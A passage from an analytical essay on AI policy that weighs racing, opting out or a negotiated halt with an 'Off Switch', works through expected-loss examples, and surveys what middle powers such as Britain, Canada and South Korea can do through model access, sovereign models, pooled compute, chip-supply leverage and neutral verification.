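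But waiting works only as long as the leader lets the technology spread. Developers can stop publishing weights, hide their methods, and block rivals from training on their models' outputs. The leader's government can cut off foreign customers, as the United States did in June 2026. If AI research speeds up greatly, a lag of a few months could become as serious as a lag of years is now. The follower would depend on the leader's goodwill just when the leader might become able to prevent anyone from catching up.

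Because powerful AI is easy to copy, it may spread quickly. If it does, a society that opts out loses little influence, since nobody keeps a decisive lead. But the danger spreads too, and the society will have to live with it whether or not it helped create it. Waiting is therefore a better response to the second premise than to the worry about catastrophe.

### Opting out alone or stopping together

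A country that opts out alone has no control over *q*, but countries can try to lower it through an agreement. Barnett and Scher propose that countries first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor AI development and stop it on demand, and halt development later, if at all. Governments could build the Off Switch before they agreed that a halt was necessary, and it would also help against terrorists or in an emergency.

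Researchers who favour a halt rate four possible futures by their risks. They rate an Off Switch followed by a halt "low" for loss of control, misuse and war, and "mid" for locking in a bad regime. They rate an American national project "high" for every risk except misuse. They also acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to set up, would delay AI's benefits, and isn't a complete strategy, because people would still have to decide when and how to start again.

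In the worked example, an agreement is better than a race even if it works rather badly. Suppose a cheater has to work secretly and hurriedly, which raises its project's chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. If it builds the AI, the country that kept its word has an expected loss of 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. The expected loss from entering a race is 23.5, so the agreement is better as long as the chance of successful cheating is below 65%.

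The chance of cheating grows over time, however. If somebody has a 5% chance each year of secretly building the AI, the cumulative chance reaches 65% after about 21 years. A halt with those odds would provide about two decades. Whether that is enough depends on what researchers learn about controlling AI during that time. Barnett and Scher think the necessary understanding could take decades.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating often reveal secrets that would help an attacker. States therefore refuse them. Katzke and Futerman discuss this problem and expect it to be smaller for superintelligence, because the project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no country's economy would yet depend on it. States could also keep their military AI away from the sites that inspectors visit.

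Their argument is stronger for large new projects than for the rest. Since ordinary businesses use the same chips, inspectors would have to check what a data centre was doing as well as where it was. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement that relies on counting chips would then lapse unless it became stricter every year.

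Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a sign that shared danger can bring rivals to an agreement. The rivals did sign it, but the Soviet Union violated it from the start. The United States could withstand the violation because it had other ways to deter an attack. A country that joins an AI agreement might need inspections from the first day, and it would be wise to keep enough people and computing power in reserve to restart its own AI work.

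### What can middle powers do?

Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea are rich and technically advanced, but none of them has a realistic chance of leading in AI. The United States and China will build AI whatever such countries decide, so the first premise is true for them, but it doesn't follow that they should join the race.

Suppose the two leaders are already racing, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, and subordination to the winner again means a loss of 20. A middle power that stays out has an expected loss of 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 20 = 32. If it enters with a 2% chance of winning and adds nothing to the danger, its expected loss is about 31.7, before paying for any computers. If it instead reduces the loss from subordination from 20 to 15, its expected loss falls to 27.75, a far larger improvement than it gets by trying to win.

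The cheapest course is to buy access to other countries' models. A country with good access can use AI in its hospitals, factories and ministries without paying to develop it. But that access is insecure. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that Anthropic had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos less than two weeks before the June cut-off. A buyer can keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback, which may be good enough as long as the gap between the best models and the cheap alternatives, which the paper calls the "frontier premium", stays small.

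Some people want Europe to secure its access by offering American data centres building permits, cheap energy and tax breaks. Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that this would only deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. She has a point about data centres, since the host pays for the power and the foreign owner can still decide who uses the chips. The host gains some influence because it could shut the site down, but it would probably do so only in an extreme crisis.

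A country that builds its own models avoids some of this dependence. According to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), more than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed theirs with dedicated investment in computing power. South Korea, a rich country with a large chip industry, has gone further than most but still finds it hard to build everything itself. In 2025 its government chose five teams to compete to build a national model, and in January 2026 it dropped one of them, the internet company Naver, for using a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

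A national model that is a year behind the world's best is still worth having, because it can keep tax offices and hospitals running when a foreign supplier cuts them off. It would do less for defence, where a year might be decisive. Britain built its own atomic bomb after the United States stopped sharing nuclear research with it in 1946, but a bomb doesn't go out of date in a few months, as an AI model can.

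Middle powers could attempt something more ambitious by pooling their resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that none of them can match the United States or China alone, but argues that together they can preserve some real choice. There is some support for this in the fact that about 18% of computing power since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China, while China has stayed within months of the leaders with a much smaller share.

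But that 18% belongs to many countries and companies that don't plan together. They would have to agree on where to put the data centres, who pays, and who gets the model first. They would also need American permission for many of the chips.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has become the best-known advocate of cooperation among middle powers. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that those not at the table are on the menu. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, thought similar reasoning lay behind Carney's visit to Europe in September. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help advance such cooperation. A joint frontier model is the hardest project to start with. Sharing warnings about cyberattacks and fixes for vulnerable software would be easier, and Chatham House's *In the face of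 growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together on cybersecurity. Countries would also keep the benefit of those fixes if they later fell out.

A few middle powers control something the leaders in AI can't do without. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider such positions valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if progress is fast and the best models pull far ahead of the rest. Since most of the world's AI computing power is less than about a year old, a supplier that stopped deliveries could slow a leader fairly soon.

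The leader can retaliate, though. The most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines contain a light source made in San Diego, so Washington could stop their production. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military protection. A threat to withhold parts is therefore more believable when the supplier wants something modest, such as guaranteed access to a model, than when it wants the leader to give up its project. Countries would also have to bargain early, because an AI that could design and run its own chip factories would eventually leave them with nothing to withhold.

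Middle powers might also help make an agreed halt work. The Astralis Foundation, a philanthropy offering about $10 million for work on middle powers' options, suggests in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* that these countries could test models independently and verify agreements as neutral parties. The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other's inspectors, but they might both accept inspectors from Switzerland or Singapore.
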